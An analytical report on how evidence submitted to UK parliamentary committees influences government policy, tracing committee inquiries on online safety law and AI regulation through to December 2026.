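Committees use evidence differently when they write their reports. One clerk described "prioritising the evidence that supports what they [MPs] wanted to say". But Geddes also saw a committee reject a member's amendments because they did not reflect the evidence it had received. Evidence can limit what members publish even when it did not give them the idea. A submission may also help a conclusion the chair already favours survive other members' objections, though this is a smaller effect than changing the chair's mind. Interviews and observation can show that members favour evidence that suits them and that evidence limits what they publish, but not how often either happens.

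### Telling influence from support

A committee may cite a submission because it persuaded the members, because it backs a decision they had already made, or because they want to please the contributor. *Role of Research in UK Parliament* (2017), a study by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, suggests that citing research to back an existing decision is common. Eleven interviewees described using research to form an opinion, and ten described using it to support one they already held. The interviewees were describing parliamentary work in general, not only committee reports.

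Citations can also understate the influence of written evidence. For *Good Evidence* (2023), Geddes interviewed 26 MPs and 24 officials about how committees handle submissions. One official said that by the time staff have analysed the written evidence, they should have a clear idea of the report's structure and a rough idea of its recommendations. Another said that hearings seldom produce a major new idea. Yet staff usually favour oral evidence when drafting, partly because members heard it themselves and it supplies quotations. A report can therefore take an idea from a written submission but cite a witness who repeated it. The LSE GV314 Group suggests that written evidence carries a quarter to a half of the weight of oral evidence, which is reasonable as a description of citations but not of influence.

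Software that searches for shared runs of words could find uncredited borrowing, but it catches direct quotation and misses paraphrase, as *Detecting text level intellectual influence with knowledge graph embeddings* (2024) explains. This is a serious weakness because clerks rewrite most of what they use. Newer programs compare meaning instead. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) uses this approach, but warns that a match might not be the result of influence and that someone has to check the passages and their context.

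Similarity can also arise because politicians choose witnesses who agree with them. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) scores how closely US Congress members' arguments resemble those of witnesses at the same hearing. Republicans' scores differed significantly depending on whether their party held the majority, which largely controls the invitations. The study takes this as a sign that Republicans used witnesses to reinforce their own views. Cross-party committees in Westminster-style parliaments are probably less able to choose witnesses this way, but their chairs still influence who appears.

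No text-matching study of a Westminster-style committee appears to have been published. Research on submissions to these parliaments often doesn't cover the committee's report. For example, *'It's Already Hard and It's Nearing Impossible'* analyses the themes of 63 submissions by rural vets to a New South Wales inquiry, but not what the committee did with them. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a better model from outside parliaments, links papers submitted to Antarctic Treaty meetings with the recommendations those meetings adopted. It separates papers that proposed a measure from those that contributed to it or only shared its subject. Making the same distinction among committee submissions would remove many false matches, though a committee member could still have had the same idea before the submission was made.

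To tell whether evidence influenced committee members or only supported what they already thought, a researcher needs a record of their views before they saw it. A researcher with access like Geddes's could record, when the inquiry opened, which recommendations the chair and staff expected to make, then list the distinctive proposals in each submission and follow both through the drafts. If a proposal was absent at the start, came from one submission and then entered a draft, that would be good evidence of influence. Committees keep their drafts private, so few researchers could do this.

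An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. When staff have more good submissions than they can summarise for members, they could choose which ones to summarise at random, and researchers could compare how often proposals from the summarised submissions and the others reached the report. If committees adopted 20% of proposals from the summarised submissions and 10% from the others, the trial would need about 200 submissions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly the written evidence from five inquiries of average size. Committees might reasonably object to leaving good evidence out of a briefing at random. Researchers could instead offer editing help to a random half of the groups planning to submit evidence, but this would test only the effect of better presentation.

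### Which submissions get used

Without such experiments, the best evidence on what makes a submission useful comes from witnesses' ratings and from the people who read submissions. In the LSE GV314 Group's survey, 47% of respondents who had presented statistics reported a moderate or big effect, compared with 35% of those who had not. The figures were 42% and 29% for policy recommendations, and 45% and 34% for accounts of how existing arrangements work.

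Some of these differences may exist only because people who appeared at hearings gave themselves higher ratings. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that this explains about eight points of the 11-point difference for accounts of existing arrangements, but only about three of the 12 points for statistics. It explains none of the difference for recommendations, because they were slightly more common in written-only evidence. The differences for statistics and recommendations are therefore more credible, though they still rely on witnesses' ratings of themselves.

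Geddes's interviewees gave similar answers. Officials had little use for general statements without new information or for statistics without sources. One MP saw little value in long summaries of the government's position or in academic papers not tied to the inquiry's questions. Officials liked short documents with clear headings and plain language, since one inquiry can bring in 500 or 600 pages. Staff also look for recommendations that recur across submissions. A proposal may have a better chance of getting into a report if several groups make it, although it would be easiest to trace there if only one group did.

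In POST's survey, parliamentary staff ranked the credibility of the methods third among the factors that decide whether they read or use a piece of research, while MPs ranked it tenth. MPs told Geddes that they mostly skim written evidence or rely on staff briefings. A technical group's evidence therefore has to satisfy both staff, who may check the references, and MPs, who may see only a sentence or two of it.

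POST's interviewees said that research was most likely to have influence at the start of an inquiry, when it could affect the terms of reference and staff had no submissions to draw on for their first briefings. Research seldom had much effect once the written evidence was in. One MP thought the most important meeting was the "Heads of Report", at which members tell the clerks what the draft should contain. A member who had missed most of the hearings could still change the report's direction there. A group that waits for the call for evidence therefore misses the early opportunity, but a sympathetic member can still raise its proposal at this meeting.

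The value of contact with clerks is the least certain. Officials find experts through colleagues and by asking academics for recommendations, and they use the name on a submission as a quick guide to whether they can trust it. One official admitted to Geddes that this could lead staff to discount valuable evidence from smaller or local groups. An MP told POST that research reached one committee mainly through specialist advisers, and that one adviser had slanted it towards their own view. Being known to officials and advisers probably helps, but nobody seems to have compared similar submissions from groups that had spoken to staff and groups that had not.

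## Case history: online safety law in the UK

Process tracing is a way of finding out what caused a decision by following one policy through dated documents. A researcher notes when each idea first appeared and who proposed it, looks for changes in the government's position after a committee reported, and checks whether other events at the time could explain them. Dates can rule influence out more firmly than they can prove it. If ministers published a proposal before a committee took it up, the committee did not give them the idea, but even when the committee came first, ministers may still have got the idea from someone else.

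The Online Safety Act 2023 suits this method because parliamentary committees examined it, or the problems behind it, at almost every stage. *Proposals to ban social media for children*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, Zayed and Lalic, 2026), explains that the Act requires social media and search companies to reduce the risk of illegal content on their services and protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties.

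### From a voluntary code to a duty of care

In May 2018 the government was considering fairly mild measures against online harm. According to the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), the main ones were a code of practice for social media companies, public reporting by the companies and a levy on them. The draft code was voluntary. In April 2019 the government's Online Harms White Paper, a statement of planned legislation, went much further, proposing a statutory duty of care enforced by a regulator. Two large inquiries were running between those dates.

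The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee had been investigating disinformation since September 2017. It heard 73 witnesses, received more than 170 submissions and obtained documents, sealed by a foreign court, about Facebook's handling of data, according to its *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019). Its interim report of July 2018 proposed a new legal category for technology companies, between a platform and a publisher, which would make them liable for posts identified as harmful. The government's reply that October did not mention this idea. The committee repeated it in its final report in February 2019, which also called for a compulsory code of ethics and a regulator able to take companies to court, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2019).

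The government replied in May 2019, a month after the White Paper. It accepted the calls for a new regulatory framework and a regulator with new powers, according to SCL's *Government publishes response to Committee report on Disinformation* (2019). It rejected the proposed new category of company and a review of electoral law. The DCMS Committee announced that the government had accepted most of its recommendations on social media regulation. That may be accurate, but the government had already published its own plans for a regulator, and it rejected the proposal most particular to the committee.

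Ministers showed some sign of paying attention. Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, told the DCMS Committee in October 2018 that its final report would be "quite helpful" and would feed into the White Paper, though he had reason to be polite when speaking to the committee. The government also wrote to the competition regulator to encourage it to investigate digital advertising, as the committee wanted, but SCL notes that the regulator had already said it was considering doing so.

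The Lords inquiry's role is easier to trace. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, sent it a detailed proposal for a duty of care. Earlier arguments had been about whether a social media company was more like a publisher or a telephone line. Woods and Perrin compared it to the owner of an office, bar or theme park, who must take reasonable steps to keep visitors safe. Under their proposal, a regulator would act against failures in how a company ran its service, but would not rule on individual posts. The House of Lords Communications Committee described the scheme at length, credited Woods and Perrin, and recommended a duty of care enforced by Ofcom.

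An idea can rarely be traced this easily from a submission to a recommendation, but the link from the recommendation to the White Paper is much weaker. The Lords published their report on 9 March 2019, less than two weeks before the White Paper was due, according to ITPro's *Lords demand 'digital supervisor' to govern tech regulation*. The White Paper came out on 8 April, and officials must have written most of it before the Lords reported. In its reply, the government largely accepted the key recommendations and considered them close to its own approach, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. It declined several proposals that would have added to its plans, including annual statements by companies on how they use data and a public-interest test for mergers that concentrate data.

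Officials could have learned about the duty of care from the hearings, since Woods spoke at the first one and the government gave evidence to the same inquiry. They could also have read about it in the Carnegie UK Trust's publications or in the Daily Telegraph, which had campaigned for a statutory duty of care since June 2018. In January 2019 the press reported the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had taken her own life in 2017 after seeing graphic images of self-harm on Instagram. The House of Lords Communications Committee wrote that her case had prompted a wider debate about young people's safety online. These pressures all favoured the same change within a few months, so the documents can't show that either inquiry was necessary for the shift.

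Parliamentary inquiries more plausibly influenced the choice of regulator. The White Paper left open whether to use an existing body or create one, and the government named Ofcom as its preference only in February 2020, eleven months after the Lords had recommended it. But Ofcom was an obvious choice because it already regulated broadcasters, so the government may have preferred it anyway.

The inquiries may have done more to build agreement than to supply ideas. In June 2019 one peer welcomed the "growing consensus" that self-regulation was failing and the agreement on a statutory duty of care (Parallel Parliament, *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report) Debate*, 2019). Such support helps a government pass a controversial law, though nobody can say how much of it came from the committees.

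### Changes to the draft bill

The government published a draft Online Safety Bill for pre-legislative scrutiny in May 2021, and a joint committee reported on it that December. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, had led the disinformation inquiry, which prepared him to be an informed and persistent critic. The DCMS Committee, under a new chair, published a separate report in January 2022. The government introduced a revised bill two months later.

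Because both versions are public, a researcher can compare them directly. The table shows four of the main differences and what became of them.

| Subject | Draft bill, May 2021 | Revised bill, March 2022 | Act, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography sites | Covered only if users could post or interact | Sites publishing their own pornography must keep children out | Kept |
| Paid-for scam adverts | Left out | The largest services must act against them | Kept |
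| Priority illegal content | Mostly left for ministers to specify later | Many more offences listed in the bill | Kept |
| Legal content harmful to adults | Large platforms had duties to address it | Parliament had a stronger role in defining it | Duties removed |

The joint committee had asked for the changes on pornography, scam adverts and priority offences. The government accepted eight key recommendations from the other committee, according to the DCMS Committee's *Committee calls for clarity on plans for new joint committee* (2022). These included the stronger role for Parliament and more detail on how companies should stop users from encountering illegal content. The announcement does not give the total number of key recommendations, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated.

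Julian Knight, the committee's chair, called its scrutiny "instrumental" in bringing about the changes. He was assessing his own committee, and the joint committee had covered many of the same issues a few weeks earlier. Credit for the revisions probably belongs to both reports and to the people who had lobbied both committees.

Some of the changes revived ideas the government already held. The joint committee recommended age checks for pornography sites, which ministers had planned under a 2017 Act and abandoned in 2019. By contrast, ministers had deliberately left paid-for scam adverts out of the draft bill. Consumer groups, banks and the financial journalist Martin Lewis had campaigned to include them, and the joint committee backed the campaign with a cross-party recommendation while officials were rewriting the bill. The recommendation may have been decisive, but ministers might have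 given way to the campaign alone.

The fourth change in the table shows that an accepted recommendation can have little lasting effect. The government gave Parliament the stronger role over legal but harmful content, which in March 2022 would have counted as a success for the committee. In November 2022 the government removed the duties on such content for adults, after critics attacked them as a threat to free speech.

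The two committees also disagreed about whether a permanent committee of both houses should oversee digital regulation. The joint committee wanted one, as the House of Lords Communications Committee had in 2019. The DCMS Committee opposed it as unnecessary and costly, and the government agreed with the DCMS Committee in its reply. The same decision therefore counts as an acceptance for the DCMS Committee and a rejection for the joint committee, and it required the government to do nothing.

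### Three inquiries with weaker results

When the Act had nearly become law, committees turned to problems it did not solve. In August 2023 the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, formerly the DCMS Committee, published a report on AI and creative technology as part of an inquiry into connected technology. The government replied nearly two months late, and the minister apologised. The committee's *Connected tech* (2024), which sets out each recommendation beside the reply, shows that the government offered little that was new.

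The committee asked for a plan to train regulators in AI and for a Whitehall unit to coordinate AI regulation and publish regular reports. The government pointed to support and coordination work it had already announced, but did not promise the reports. The committee also wanted the government to drop its plan for a broad copyright exception for text and data mining, the bulk copying of works for computer analysis, which AI developers use for training. The government had already done so. The committee also wanted an international treaty on performers' rights ratified by the time the government replied. The government had begun a consultation two weeks after the report, building on an earlier one, and expected the treaty to come into force in the second half of 2024.

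A generous coder could count most of these replies as acceptance, but under Monk's rules for Australian reports, nearly all would count as rejection because the action was already under way. Later events support the stricter reading, at least on copyright. The government had promised a code of practice agreed between AI companies and the creative industries, but the talks failed in early 2024. That December, a new government proposed a copyright exception from which rights holders could opt out, so the committee did not get even the policy that ministers had seemed to support.

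The Education Committee published its report on children's screen time in May 2024, just after the prime minister had called a general election. The committee wanted to raise the "digital age of consent", the age at which children can agree to companies processing their personal data, above 13. It also wanted statutory guidance on phones in schools and advice on screen use shared by all departments. The new Labour government refused to make statutory rules. City AM's *Government slammed over digital safety, as MPs demand tougher screen time controls* reports that the government saw too little evidence that screen time caused mental health problems, and said that most schools already had phone policies. Helen Hayes, the committee's chair, replied that teachers facing angry parents needed legal backing.

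Ministers also resisted raising the digital age of consent to 16 when it came up in debate. In March 2025 a Liberal Democrat MP proposed the change in an amendment to a data bill. The minister, Chris Bryant, replied that it was difficult to know whether the Online Safety Act went far enough before it was fully in force, according to Woodhouse and colleagues. The public bill committee voted the amendment down.

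The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began its inquiry into misinformation and harmful algorithms after the riots that followed a fatal attack on children in Southport in 2024. Its July 2025 report called the Online Safety Act "already out of date". According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), the committee wanted new legislation on generative AI platforms, duties on companies to demote content that fact-checkers had found misleading, and independent research into recommendation algorithms. It also asked for a new body to oversee digital advertising, which rewards content that attracts attention.

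The government agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but rejected most of the resulting recommendations. It said that the Act already covered AI-generated content, although Ofcom had told the committee that the legal position was "not entirely clear". The government promised only to keep advertising under review. *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, by the law firm Wiggin, calls the response "a classic of its genre", with much discussion and few commitments.

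### The 2026 law on children's social media use

The government soon reconsidered some of these rejected recommendations. In 2025 it told petitioners that it was not inclined to support a ban on social media for under-16s. In January 2026 it was considering one. By December, after a series of unusually well-documented steps, it had laid regulations before Parliament to introduce the ban.

Pressure to ban under-16s from social media was already building before 2026. More than 132,000 people had signed the petition, and Australia's ban had taken effect in December 2025. In January 2026 more than 60 Labour MPs called for a British ban, as did the Conservative leader and Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna had been murdered in 2023. The government announced a consultation on 19 January. Two days later the House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 for an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools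 Bill that would in effect impose a ban, according to Perkins Coie's *The UK's Proposed Under‑16 Social Media Ban*. Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, had proposed the amendment. Coast FM's *Logging off* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had at first opposed an outright ban but faced growing pressure from other parties and his own MPs.

Child protection organisations disagreed about a ban. The NSPCC, a children's charity, and the Molly Rose Foundation, set up in Molly Russell's memory, were among 42 signatories of a statement against it. They called a ban a "blunt response" (quoted by Woodhouse and colleagues) and argued that it would drive children and the dangers they faced to other parts of the internet. They asked instead for stricter enforcement of age limits and of rules on risky features.

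In February the government promised to add new powers to the bill so that it could act quickly after the consultation, as the legal blog ObiterJ (2026) recorded. The Commons rejected the Lords amendment by 307 votes to 173 in March, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. The two houses then sent the bill back and forth, changing the text in each round. The final Act says that the minister "must" use the new power after the consultation, where an earlier version said "may", as Lewis Silkin (2026) points out. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) also required ministers to publish a progress statement within three months and lay the first regulations within a year of that statement, with up to six months more if they explained the delay.

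The Act left ministers to decide what restrictions were appropriate and did not itself require a ban. On 27 April, two days before the bill became law, a minister told the Commons that the government would impose some age or functionality restriction for under-16s whatever the consultation found. DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that such statements do not create legal obligations. Lord Nash nonetheless treated the minister's statement as binding and thanked the government for conceding what the amendment would have achieved, according to Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026).

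The government announced a ban on social media for under-16s on 15 June. More than 116,000 people had responded to the consultation, and nine in ten parents supported a ban, according to the technology department's press release, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (DSIT, 2026). Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the plan. The government laid the regulations on 8 December, and Parliament still has to approve them. Under-16s are due to lose their accounts on 26 May 2027. The ban covers services where users see each other's content and which have either an infinite feed or features that encourage continued use, such as likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms, according to the culture department's announcement, *Childhood first* (DCMS, 2026). Platforms can avoid the ban by removing those features (Self, *Under-16s to face social media ban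 from May 2027*, 2026). The Liberal Democrats called the plan "riddled with loopholes".

The next table follows the committees' rejected proposals up to that point.

| Recommendation | First reply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the digital age of consent (Education, 2024) | Refused | Ministers can now set it anywhere from 13 to 16 |
| Put limits on phones in schools on a legal footing (Education, 2024) | Refused | The 2026 Act provides for restrictions |
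| Legislate on generative AI platforms (Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) | Refused | Age limits planned for some chatbot functions |
| Make platforms give less prominence to misleading content (Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) | Not adopted | Absent from the Act's online safety provisions and the December announcement |
| Regulate digital advertising more closely (Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) | Under review | Absent from both |

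Both Education Committee proposals reappeared within two years of the report, though the new power over the digital age of consent has no effect until ministers use it. The phone provision appears in a guide to the Act by the law firm Reed Smith. The planned chatbot rules would set a minimum age of 18 for AI "romantic companions" and restrict similar functions for under-18s on other chatbots. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried about a different danger, AI-generated misinformation. In May 2026 it asked the government to revisit the committee's 2025 report, so it evidently did not think its recommendations had been met.

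A rejection is therefore not always final, but the timing strongly suggests that this change came from the campaign in Parliament rather than the screen time inquiry. The government strengthened its commitments as the Lords kept voting, and the wording changed while the two houses were negotiating over it. According to Westminster Brief, a shadow minister said that things had changed only because of the united opposition, Lord Nash and the Raise the Age campaign. The shadow minister had an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support much of the claim.

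The Education Committee called for a statutory ban only in May 2026, according to SCL's *Social media to be banned for under-16s*, after ministers had committed to some restriction and a month before they chose a ban. Its recommendation may have contributed to that choice. The committee also wanted to restrict infinite scrolling, disappearing messages and algorithm-driven content for under-18s, which closely resemble the features in the December regulations. But Lord Nash had already described addictive features and harmful algorithms as the focus of the government's promise in April. The 2024 report could have had a less visible effect by giving peers and MPs evidence to use in debate. A researcher could check this by searching the debates for references to the report and asking Lord Nash's team where the amendment came from.

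### Draft bills compared with free-standing inquiries

On this evidence, scrutiny of the draft bill changed more than the free-standing inquiries did. New duties followed within months and are now law, including at least one that ministers had previously decided against. The 2019 reports mostly agreed with plans already in preparation, and the government made few new commitments in its first replies to the three later inquiries.

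However, the comparison overstates the influence of pre-legislative scrutiny. By the time a government publishes a draft bill, it has decided to legislate, found time for the bill and assigned officials to draft it. A committee then only has to persuade it to add or alter a clause. The committees that ran free-standing inquiries from 2023 to 2025 were asking for new rules from ministers who first wanted to see how the existing Act worked. They might have had more success in 2018, or less if the disinformation scandal had not already put Facebook on the front pages.

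Scam adverts allow a fairer comparison between free-standing inquiries and inquiries into draft bills, because committees raised the problem in both. In March 2021 the Commons Work and Pensions Committee, reporting on pension scams, asked the government to include online financial fraud in its planned law. The draft bill, published two months later, covered fraud in users' posts but not in paid-for adverts. Ministers added the adverts only after the joint committee had examined the draft. The free-standing inquiry may have helped to get users' posts covered, and the draft bill inquiry may have helped to win the larger concession on adverts, though the campaign outside Parliament had also grown in the meantime.

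One bill is limited evidence for a general rule, and a group can't count on a bill being published in draft. No committee examined the 2026 power over children's social media in draft, because the government added it to a bill already before Parliament. Anyone who wanted to change its wording had to find a peer or an MP willing to propose an amendment.

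## Case history: AI inquiries in the UK Parliament

Parliament has passed a law on online safety but none on frontier AI, although committees of both houses have been reporting on AI since 2018. Their requests have grown stronger. In 2018 and 2020 peers advised against a general AI law, while in November 2026 a Commons committee asked for a legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Between those reports, a government agreed with another committee that Britain needed AI legislation but did not introduce it.

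### The Lords reports of 2018, 2020 and 2024

A temporary Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The committee considered a general law on AI inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on existing regulators. In December 2020 the Lords published a follow-up, *No Room for Complacency*, which reviewed the government's progress and reached the same conclusion on regulation. It recommended that each regulator look for gaps in its own sector. It also recommended a cabinet committee on AI, whose first task would be a five-year strategy, and a chief data officer to promote the safe use of AI and data in public services.

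The government's reply was friendly but promised little. The government pointed to a forum where three regulators had begun coordinating their digital work in July 2020, five months before the report. It said a working group would consider the recommendations on regulation, and responsibility for AI policy would stay divided between two departments. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*, noted that the reply mostly described existing initiatives. Most of the reply would count as rejection under Monk's rules for Australian reports.

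The government later met two of the requests. It published a national AI strategy in 2021, but it had told the peers that it was already considering one on the advice of another body, the AI Council. The cabinet committee took almost six years. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced one on 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A researcher who tracked the 2020 recommendation until then would have to record it as implemented, but the announcement does not mention the Lords, and by 2026 a prime minister had many other reasons to put ministers in charge of AI.

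The next major Lords report had a worse reception. The Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee thought the government had come to focus too much on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL, the committee wanted a shift towards the technology's opportunities and towards near-term security and social risks. It also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the regulator that oversees them. The technology department rejected the committee's findings in a statement on the day of publication.

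Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, appeared before the peers four days later. The transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), shows that the department and the committee disagreed even about what the report had recommended. The chair, Baroness Stowell, asked why the department had rejected the report. Donelan said the two sides had a lot in common but did not "align perfectly", and that she had understood the report to call for more emphasis on risks. Stowell replied that one of its main findings was that the government paid too much attention to extreme safety issues and too little to opportunities. Donelan disagreed with that too, because she saw safety and innovation as "two sides of the same coin".

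The report could hardly have changed the government's immediate plans. On the day of the hearing, the department published its response to the consultation on its AI white paper, and it must have written most of that response before the peers reported. Donelan said one reason for not legislating was that a law might be out of date by the time it passed. The hearing did produce some smaller commitments. When a peer reported worries at University College London about a fall in AI doctorates, Donelan said the number of students would be maintained and offered to have the research funding agency write with the details.

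The committee asked what more the government should do about catastrophic risk, but it mainly argued for paying more attention to other subjects. A more influential report might therefore have been a setback for a group concerned with catastrophic risk. An inquiry can move policy away from what a contributor wants, so a group may need to give evidence to prevent that even if it has no interest in the inquiry's starting question. In 2025 a new government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name fits the peers' interest in near-term security, but the change of government explains it at least as well.

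### The promised AI bill

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated the governance of AI in 2023 and 2024 and reported in May 2024, shortly before the general election. The new Labour government replied on 10 January 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025). It agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed. It said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and would give AISI a basis in law (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025).

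Judging by the dates, the committee deserves little of the credit for this, though on paper it is the biggest success of any UK inquiry into AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised "binding regulation" of those companies, and the government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The January reply therefore repeated a policy that Labour had announced before the election. The committee had addressed its report to a Conservative government that was reluctant to legislate, and the answer changed when Labour took office.

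The inquiry may have had an earlier effect. It had been taking evidence since 2023, and the people who wrote Labour's manifesto could have read its interim report or followed its hearings. The reply alone cannot show whether the inquiry influenced them, but drafts of the manifesto or interviews with its writers might.

By October 2026, 21 months after accepting the Commons' recommendation for an AI bill, the government had not introduced one. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a narrower power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that they had not used it. By contrast, the government at first dismissed the Lords' proposal for a cabinet committee but eventually adopted it.

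### Why no bill had followed by autumn 2026

Economic policy is the explanation that covers the longest period. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer, prime minister until July 2026, made growth a priority and repeatedly said it would depend partly on AI. A bill that developers saw as a burden would have fitted poorly with that policy. But the same party had promised both growth and binding rules in 2024, so prioritising growth does not alone explain why the promise of binding rules lapsed.

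Reorganisation may explain part of the later delay. Burnham abolished the technology department soon after taking office in July 2026 and spread its work across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of that work had still not been assigned to a department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). This could have held up a bill over the summer and autumn, but the reorganisation came a year and a half after the promise. There was some continuity, because Kanishka Narayan, already a minister for AI in the old department, became AI minister in two departments and began attending Cabinet.

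Narayan gave a different reason at Labour's party conference that autumn. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer Breese interviewed, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains a model on their work without a licence, but the law does not forbid training as such.

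Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the argument would not address the committees' concern about models used in Britain. American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced ones abroad, so a rule against training in Britain does not control them.

In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest reason yet for not passing a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said that Britain could lose access to the best models, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI might lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks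 to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Fear of losing access is probably the main reason ministers opposed a law at the end of 2026, because it gave them a specific harm to avoid and officials shared it. It is less certain that this fear stopped the bill in 2025, since ministers may have found the argument later, when they had to defend a promise they had not kept. Reynolds spoke of what might happen and of competition between the United States and China, but did not report a threat from Washington or a company, so the fear is not evidence of direct American pressure.

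Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He and Reynolds agree that the leading developers are foreign, but Byrne thinks those companies would not want to leave the British market, while Reynolds thinks they could do without it. A researcher could compare how soon developers release models in Britain and in the European Union, which has rules for frontier AI, but neither politician seems to have based the argument on such a comparison.

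### The human rights committee's report

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It had launched its inquiry 14 months earlier, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its witnesses included academics, campaigners, large technology companies, regulators and Narayan. Its specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at the University of Birmingham.

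The report focuses on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy when AI causes harm. The committee found that developers were too free to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. It wanted a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for companies that damage human rights. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations, including duties on developers to check for risks and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions.

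The inquiry heard from the AI safety group LawZero, but the committee's summary contains little about losing control of advanced AI. The inquiry's subject is enough to explain this, since an AI safety group that speaks to a human rights committee will usually be helping it with human rights questions. Such a group may still benefit from the result, because duties on developers and a regulator with strong sanctions could later serve other purposes, even if the committee wanted them for equality reasons.

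As the Joint Committee on Human Rights was finishing its work, a new prime minister took office and abolished the department responsible for AI. The committee was reassured that Narayan remained AI minister and thought its evidence was still relevant. The government's reply was due by 14 November under the usual two-month rule. Reynolds's remarks three weeks after that date make a broad AI bill look unlikely, although they concerned frontier AI rather than every use of AI that the committee wanted to regulate.

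### *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report accepts that AI could make Britain much richer and argues that people will not adopt it unless they trust it. This argument suits ministers who care about growth, because it presents regulation as a condition of growth rather than a sacrifice of growth for safety.

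The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework. Six of them appear below beside the nearest government position in early December.

| Gap | Government position by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | AISI will publish ideas for international standards |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Companies cooperate with AISI voluntarily |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Burnham wants independent experts to check developers and offers AISI's help |
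| No evidence of safety before release | Reynolds opposes a legal duty of independent testing |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Burnham wants an international agreement on prompt reporting |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Reynolds opposes a law to regulate frontier AI |

The other four gaps concern controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release, safeguards for irreversible releases, legal liability, and whistleblower protection. The fear of irreversible release is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A power to halt a model would come too late once people around the world had copies.

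The committee thought no single remedy would be enough. It suggested the government might need specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It asked ministers for a strategy explaining how new and existing laws would fit together.

On some of these points, the committee and the government share an aim but disagree about whether the law should compel companies to meet it. On 30 November, 12 days after the report, Burnham set out four international "guardrails", which include openness about risks, quick reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and the ability to step in when AI goes wrong. A researcher could match these to four of the committee's gaps and count them as partial acceptance, but that would be generous, because the committee had asked mainly for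 domestic law. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about its safety. An international agreement without legal duties at home would not solve that problem.

The government's formal response is due by 18 January 2027. Reynolds's interview took place less than three weeks after publication, and ministers sometimes change their initial position. For example, the government dropped its opposition to a social media ban for under-16s within about a year.

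### Access to the October hearing

Witnesses from outside the large companies had unusually good access to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its first hearing, on 13 October 2026, had three panels of about an hour each, according to the programme for the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Aengus Lynch (AI researcher), Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards), Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
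| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
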